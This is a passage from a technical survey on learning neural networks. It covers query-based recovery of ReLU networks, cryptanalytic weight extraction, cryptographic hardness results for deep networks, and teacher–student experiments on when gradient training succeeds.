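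The hard part of the proof is handling clusters of bends. On a random line, two bends are very likely to be well separated unless their neurons switch at almost the same boundary in input space. A cluster of such neurons behaves almost like one or two neurons at a common boundary, or like a linear function. If it behaves like neurons at a common boundary, subtracting the formulas on the two sides of the cluster gives a suitable boundary. For the narrow bump, the subtraction gives zero, which also approximates the bump well unless its weights are large.

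Finally, the algorithm fits the candidates' coefficients by linear regression. The resulting network may be much wider than the target because every pair of intervals adds a candidate.

The theorem covers every one-hidden-layer ReLU network, with coefficients of either sign, biases and any number of neurons. If the coefficients are 1 or −1, the weight vectors have length at most R and the biases are at most B, the running time and the number of queries are polynomial in d, k, R, B and 1/ε. The comparable guarantee that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove for random examples requires positive coefficients and no biases.

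Under stronger assumptions, the learner can recover the target exactly, matching its output at every input. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) assumes that the weights are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as two pieces with the same linear formula. Binary search then works, and about k(d + log(1/ρ)) queries are enough, where ρ measures how far the network is from such a coincidence. Tiny random changes to the weights almost always make ρ large enough for the bound to be polynomial.

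### Noisy answers and arbitrary activations

Searching for bends requires accurate answers. If each answer can be off by η, a slope measured over a distance h can be off by 2η/h, and h has to be small. The method also fails for smooth activations, which have no bends.

Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, avoids both problems. The target is

f(x) = Σ gᵢ(vᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to n,

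where each unit vector vᵢ is a "feature" and each gᵢ is an unknown function of one variable, called the response. There may be more features than input dimensions, a situation that interpretability researchers call superposition. A query returns the value of some function that differs from f by at most η at every input.

Liu makes two assumptions besides the normalisation gᵢ(0) = 0:

- The responses have slopes of at most L.
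- The sine of the angle between any two features is at least some α > 0.

Under these conditions, the algorithm tolerates any η below 1/N, where N is some polynomial in d, n, L, 1/α, 1/ε and a chosen radius R. Its running time and number of queries are polynomial in N. With high probability, the function it outputs is within ε of f at every input of length at most R. It also returns a list of directions, each within ε of some vᵢ or −vᵢ. The list can omit a feature only if its response is within ε of a linear function on the interval from −R to R.

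No algorithm could identify linear features, because a function such as 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ could be one feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) or two features along the axes. Liu's theorem shows that for well-separated features this is the only ambiguity, even when the features greatly outnumber the dimensions.

The algorithm looks for the features in the Fourier transform of f. Since gᵢ(vᵢ·x) varies only along vᵢ, its frequencies all lie on the line through the origin in that direction, so n features give n lines. To find them, the learner queries pairs of points x − Δ/2 and x + Δ/2 and averages the product of the two answers over many x. For the single feature cos(5v·x), the product is

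½cos(10v·x) + ½cos(5v·Δ).

When x is spread widely, the first term averages to nearly zero, leaving a wave that is a function of the shift Δ. If v = (0.6, 0.8), shifting along the first axis gives frequency 3 and shifting along the second gives frequency 4. Shifting along both at once shows whether the two components of v have the same sign. Random examples don't provide these pairs of inputs, because two independent Gaussian inputs practically never differ in only one or two coordinates.

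With several features, the learner must also work out which frequencies belong together. Liu's algorithm chooses random coordinate axes and tries a grid of values for the first two coordinates of a frequency. It then extends each candidate one coordinate at a time, keeping only those with substantial Fourier weight nearby. The random axes keep the lines apart in the first two coordinates, so each candidate away from the origin can match at most one line, and the number of candidates stays polynomial. Once it has the directions, the algorithm measures the transform along each line and inverts it to get the responses.

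With the same small amount of noise, Li and colleagues' network is easy to learn from queries and, if the lattice assumption holds, hard to learn from random examples. All its neurons share the direction w, so it is a single feature in Liu's sense, and Liu's algorithm learns it from answers with errors of inverse polynomial size. The hardness theorem allows noise that small. Chen, Klivans and Meka's result could not rule out noise as the explanation for the difference, because it assumes exact answers while the hardness theorem requires slightly noisy labels.

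Larger errors are harder to handle. For a single ReLU and arbitrarily wrong labels, *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose error is at most a constant times that of the best-fitting ReLU, plus ε.

### How far recovery extends to deeper networks

Daniely and Granot also recover networks with two hidden layers. A first-layer neuron switches at a flat boundary in input space, while a second-layer neuron's boundary can bend where it crosses a first-layer one. Their algorithm uses this difference to identify the first-layer neurons, recovers them, then treats the rest as a one-hidden-layer network. Besides general position, it requires a first layer no wider than the input, so that the learner can produce any first-layer activity it needs to test. The output must also respond to every change in a single first-layer neuron's activity, which is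 true of most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

For greater depths, *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that recovers every weight of certain polynomial networks, one layer at a time. The activation must be an even power t^p with p at least 4, all weights after the first layer must be non-negative, and the layers must get narrower towards the output. The weight matrices must also be well conditioned, and a further condition keeps the neurons in each layer distinguishable. With L layers of weights, the algorithm needs about d^(L²+O(L)) queries. Fitting the output as a general polynomial would take about d^(p^(L−1)), which is d^64 for p = 4 and L = 4. The algorithm's bound is polynomial for fixed depth, but hardly practical.

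For deep ReLU networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) improved on an earlier attack that needed exponential time, and tested the new attack on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. Such attacks first find each neuron's weights up to sign and scale, then find the signs. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), all earlier work had managed the first step only on networks of up to three layers, so the eight-layer demonstration can't have been a complete extraction from queries alone. One obstacle is that bends in the network's output caused by deeper layers get mixed up with those caused by the layer under attack.

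In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out complete attacks on a range of ReLU networks without knowing their depth or widths. Their method tries larger and larger widths for each layer. If the guess is too large, the recovered weights of the next layer end in zeros, and the number of zeros equals the excess width. These experiments don't guarantee that extraction works on all deep networks.

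### Networks that stay hard to learn

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every deep network, even by choosing the inputs, because a deep enough network can compute a pseudorandom function. Such a function has a secret key, and no efficient algorithm can tell its answers from those of a truly random function, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Valiant observed that pseudorandom functions therefore can't be learned from queries. A successful learner could predict the function's value at a new input, but a truly random yes/no function is equally likely to give either answer there, after any number of queries.

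Proving that networks are hard to learn from queries requires more than hardness from random examples. Take the earlier rounded equations modulo 17 with the secret (3, 5), where answers up to 8 count as low. A learner that chooses the coefficients can query (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0). The answers are low, low, high and high, and only 3 fits all four as the first number of the secret. The learner can find the second number in the same way. The two-hidden-layer networks that Chen and colleagues built from such equations in 2022 are therefore easy to learn from queries. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) proves hardness for two hidden layers from a related rounding problem, but also only for random examples.

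Chen and colleagues prove that deeper networks remain hard to learn even when the learner can make queries. Much as they did with parities, they extend a pseudorandom function from bits to real inputs by reading signs as bits. Here the network subtracts a penalty when any input is near zero, and it outputs zero if the result is negative. Suppose a learner queries (0.8, −1.3, 0.00001). The attacker looks up the pseudorandom function at 101, subtracts the penalty for the third coordinate and returns zero. The attacker can answer every real-valued query this way without knowing the key, so a successful learner would break the pseudorandom function.

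Searching for bends also fails against this construction. The output depends on the key only through the function's values on bit strings, and the penalty hides the transitions between those values. The bends that remain visible come from the penalty and the final cutoff at zero, which are the same for every key.

If the pseudorandom function needs L hidden layers, the hard network needs L + 2. Known constructions use circuits of threshold gates, which a ReLU network can simulate layer by layer. The shallowest construction based on a widely accepted assumption has depth 4, so the hard network has six hidden layers. The assumption is decisional Diffie-Hellman, which is roughly that someone who sees gᵃ and gᵇ in a suitable group can't tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. Other constructions are based on learning with errors and have a larger, unspecified constant depth.

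Quantum computers break the Diffie-Hellman assumption, and its classical security is less certain since Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in older cryptography without naming the affected schemes. If Diffie-Hellman is among them, the six-layer bound may lose its support, but the bound based on learning with errors doesn't depend on Diffie-Hellman.

Qian cites a proof that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard for quantum learners, even with quantum queries, if ring learning with errors is hard. Ring learning with errors uses structured lattices, so the quantum attack of November 2026 makes its hardness a less convincing assumption, but doesn't refute it.

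The worst case remains open for networks with between one and six hidden layers. Lowering the upper limit of six by this method would require a pseudorandom function computable by threshold circuits of depth 3, and whether one exists is a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

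## Experiments on when gradient training succeeds

In practice, learners usually get random examples, not answers to queries, and they train networks by gradient descent. Most experiments on when this training succeeds use a teacher–student design. The experimenter fixes one network, the teacher, and uses it to label random inputs. A second network, the student, starts from random weights and trains on the labeled inputs.

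With photographs, nobody knows the lowest error that a network of a given size can reach, so a high error may only mean that the network is too small. A student of the teacher's form that is at least as wide can always reach zero error by copying the teacher's weights, so if it doesn't, it had too little data or the training failed. Some experimenters rule out a lack of data by computing the gradient from exact averages over all inputs. Others draw fresh examples at every step, which at least stops the student from memorising them.

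### Widening the teacher

Mondelli and Montanari ran simulations around the widths at which their tensor conjecture implies that learning becomes hard. With input dimension d = 50, they used teachers of 50, 350 and 2,500 neurons, or roughly d, d^(3/2) and d². Each student had the same width as its teacher and was trained with stochastic gradient descent in one pass over 5 million examples. Students recovered the teacher's weights less accurately as the width grew, and they predicted well only when they recovered the weights.

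This result fits the theory but hardly tests the conjecture. The activation was tanh(5t/2), while the theorem is about a cubic. A tanh network also has an informative fifth moment, and known algorithms can decompose tensors of order 5 with far more than d^(3/2) components. All the students were trained for the same number of steps, although the widest had 50 times as many weights as the narrowest, so the decline could reflect the limits of stochastic gradient descent in that many steps.

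### Widening the student

Livni and colleagues tested whether a student network trains faster when it is wider than the teacher network that labels its data. The teacher had 150 inputs and 60 ReLU neurons, and the students had 60, 120, 240 or 480 neurons. Over 100,000 iterations on randomly generated examples, the wider students converged much faster.

Livni and colleagues also explain why extreme width makes fitting easy. If a student has at least as many hidden neurons as there are examples, random hidden weights usually give the examples linearly independent vectors of hidden-layer outputs. Least squares can then find output coefficients that fit every label. But they note that such a network will overfit, so this doesn't show that width makes learning easier.

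Much smaller amounts of extra width also help. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026, *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*) used a ReLU teacher with 17 perpendicular weight vectors, output coefficients of 1 and no biases. They followed gradient descent with exact Gaussian averages from 10,000 random starts. Their equations involve only the inner products between weight vectors, not d. The table shows how often students matched the teacher and how often they got stuck with some neurons pointing away from the teacher neurons they should match.

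| Student neurons | Matched the teacher | Stuck, 1 reversed | Stuck, 2 reversed | Stuck, 3 reversed | Stuck, 4 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1% | 27.5% | 29.1% | 18.9% | 7.6% |
| 18 | 59.3% | 0% | 2.1% | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| 19 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0% |

A reversed neuron causes a large error, and the other neurons adjust to compensate for it. Once they have, the gradient is zero, so training no longer corrects the reversed neuron. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of an extra neuron by adding an inactive one to a stuck student and disturbing the weights slightly. The enlarged student escaped, while a student of the original width returned to the point where it had been stuck.

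The gain from the second extra neuron is less certain than it looks in the table. In a separate comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report a success rate for 19 neurons of only 77.5 percent under plain gradient descent, and 99.5 percent when the output coefficients are also trained. The gain from the first extra neuron appears in both sets of results.

Gradient descent with 17 neurons failed on this teacher 87 percent of the time, although other algorithms can learn it easily. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and its coefficients are positive, so simultaneous diagonalisation of the fourth moment finds the weights up to sign, and the first moment then gives the signs.

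### Changing the teacher's weights

Teachers of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared three kinds:

- Spread-out teachers have weight vectors that point in directions as different as possible, and half of their output coefficients are negative.
- Standard teachers have random weights and no biases.
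- Clustered teachers have all their weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, and all their coefficients are 1.

The teachers had either two inputs and 2 to 16 neurons, or 2 to 16 inputs and four neurons. For each of ten teachers per setting, 50 students trained on 10,000 Gaussian examples. In almost every setting, students matched the spread-out teachers most often and the clustered ones least often. Students succeeded less often when the teacher had more neurons and more often when it had more inputs.

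Teachers with only positive coefficients were the hardest to learn, even though positive coefficients help in theory. This may be because a run counted as a success only if its loss fell below 10^(−18), which practically requires an exact copy of the teacher, however close together its weight vectors are. The clustered teachers also had biases, which the theorems for positive networks exclude.

Biases can cause a separate failure, in which a student neuron's switching point drifts beyond all the data. The neuron is then either off for every example and gets no gradient, or on for every example and acts as a linear function. This happened most with teachers whose coefficients all had the same sign. With mixed signs, students more often got stuck with every switching point still inside the data. In a two-neuron version that Sandbrink and colleagues analysed exactly, both student neurons copy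 the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched.

They also swapped the signs, giving spread-out teachers equal coefficients and clustered teachers mixed ones. Students did only slightly better with either kind of teacher than with the original clustered teachers, so high success rates required variety in both the directions and the signs. Training the output coefficients faster and the biases more slowly also helped, but switching to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did not.

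### Targets built to be hard

Goel and colleagues trained student networks to fit the teacher networks from their lower bound, each of which depends on a hidden set of coordinates. With d = 14, the tanh teachers used 7 coordinates and 128 neurons, and the ReLU teachers used 8 coordinates and 256 neurons. The students were five times as wide as their teachers and trained on 6,000 examples. Their training error fell almost to zero, but their error on 1,000 test examples stayed high.

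This result agrees with the lower bound, but the failure could also be due to a lack of data. The students had 10,241 or 20,481 parameters, more than the number of examples, so they could memorise the labels. An algorithm designed for this construction would have had plenty of data, because there are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 coordinates out of 14 and a computer could check them all quickly. Using fresh examples at every step would have helped distinguish a training failure from a shortage of data.

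In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) used fresh examples to train ReLU networks on parities, here products of r out of d random signs. They tried d = 10, 20 and 30, r = 2, 3 and 4, batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, and networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. For every combination of these settings, at least one learning rate gave perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs.

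On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to r, much as the statistical query bounds predict. The networks did no better than guessing for most of the training, and then their error dropped suddenly.

In Barak and colleagues' histograms of a million trials, no training run succeeded early. Trying random subsets until one fits would take a similar time and produce a similar curve, but it would sometimes succeed early by chance. The network's time to success also depended mainly on its initial weights, and much less on the choice of training examples.

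Their explanation is that the gradient contains a faint signal from the start. With d = 31 input signs, r = 4 of them relevant, a single ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1 is on when most of the signs are positive. If the loss is minus the label times the output, the gradient for weight j is minus the average of y·xⱼ, where inputs that leave the neuron off count as zero. For a relevant coordinate, y·xⱼ is the product of the three other relevant signs, because xⱼ² = 1. For an irrelevant one, it is a product of five signs. The averages are about 0.0025 and 0.00028 in size, so the relevant weights move about nine times as fast. An average over about 100,000 examples has a random error as large as the gap between the two averages. In training, the largest change in any weight kept growing while the loss was still flat.

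For d = 40 and r = 3, widening the network reduced training time only up to a point, whereas a parallel random search would have kept getting faster. The networks' success is also weak evidence about how hard parities are for other methods, since Gaussian elimination solves the noiseless version quickly.

### Many sudden drops make a smooth curve

The error of large practical networks usually falls smoothly as a power of the amount of data or computing time, a relationship called a scaling law. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows how scaling laws can arise from many sudden drops in error.

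The simulated teacher network had 2,048 inputs and 1,024 neurons with perpendicular weight vectors. Its activation was the fourth Hermite polynomial, so the information exponent was 4 and each neuron took a long time to learn. The p-th neuron had an output coefficient proportional to p^(−0.8). In theory, the student network learns this neuron suddenly, after a time roughly proportional to p^0.8, and the error then drops by the square of the coefficient.

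| Teacher neurons found | Time, relative to the first | Share of the squared error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44% |
| 10 | 6 | 83% |
| 100 | 40 | 97% |
| 1,024 | 256 | 100% |

These figures follow from the formula and ignore differences between starting weights. The later drops are so small and numerous that the total error follows a smooth curve. If the best width is chosen for each amount of computing time, the theory predicts an error proportional to that time to the power −1/3. The simulation gave a slightly steeper slope. A student with m neurons learns roughly the m largest teacher neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the student's width therefore reduces the error that training can't remove by about a third, as long as the student is much narrower than the teacher.

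The simulation used exact averages, so it doesn't show how much data training needs. Ren and colleagues prove that, for this activation, online gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows as d³ times a polynomial in the number of neurons. For d = 2,048, d³ alone is about 8.6 billion. Their theorem also requires the number of teacher neurons to be at most a small power of d, while the simulation used d/2.

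### Why practical data may be easier

Livni and colleagues also tested gradient descent on a practical task, detecting pedestrians in small images. They collected 200,000 image patches, converted them to standard features that describe edges, and used half for training and half for testing. Networks with 40 hidden neurons reached test errors below 10 percent with either ReLU or squared activations. A greedy algorithm that adds one squared neuron at a time did slightly better and ran much faster.

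A small network did well on photographs, while a much larger one failed on Goel and colleagues' target, which has only 14 inputs. But the pedestrian networks had far more examples, and the features made their task easier. An error of several percent also counts as success on the pedestrian task, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues would have counted it as a failure.

Of the explanations for why training succeeds, excess width has the most direct evidence. Livni and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each varied the student's width while keeping the teacher fixed, and wider students trained better. Width can't be the whole explanation, because students five times as wide as the teacher failed on Goel and colleagues' target, and extra width stopped helping with parities.

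Practical targets may also have informative low-order moments. The parity experiments test this idea on artificial data. A parity's first informative moment has order r, and training slowed as r increased. None of these experiments measured which moments are informative in a practical data set.

Accepting a moderate error helps if a few neurons account for most of the output. In Ren and colleagues' model, 10 of the 1,024 neurons remove 83 percent of the error, but only because the researchers chose coefficients that shrink quickly. The smooth scaling laws seen in practice are consistent with this, but other mechanisms could also produce them.

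Structure in the inputs has had the least direct testing. The artificial experiments all used Gaussian inputs or random signs, and the pedestrian test did not compare its images with versions that lacked their structure. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) comes closer to practice by using as its teacher an image network already trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. But its students differ in width, so comparing them is another test of excess width.

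### From small runs to general claims

Another algorithm may succeed where gradient descent fails, as happens with Huang and colleagues' teacher network and with noiseless parities. Even using a different learning rate for the biases can change the result. Experiments can therefore show that a particular training method does poorly on a problem, but not that the problem is hard for every algorithm.

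A successful run at one size also doesn't show how training time grows with size. Suppose training time grows as d^(½ ln d), which is faster than any polynomial. Between d = 10 and d = 30, it increases 23-fold, the same as d^2.85. If the two curves are scaled to match at those endpoints, they differ by only about 15 percent at d = 20, which variation between runs could easily hide. At d = 1,000, they differ by a factor of about 3,000. Barak and colleagues saw the growth get steeper on their larger parity problems, so a power law fitted to the small ones would have underestimated training time on the larger ones.

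Theory can help with larger sizes by describing how training behaves as the width and the input dimension d grow together. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) does this for squared activations, with widths proportional to d and the number of examples proportional to d². *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies online gradient descent when the student and teacher share an architecture. Both assume Gaussian-type models, so extending their predictions to practical data would still require experiments.
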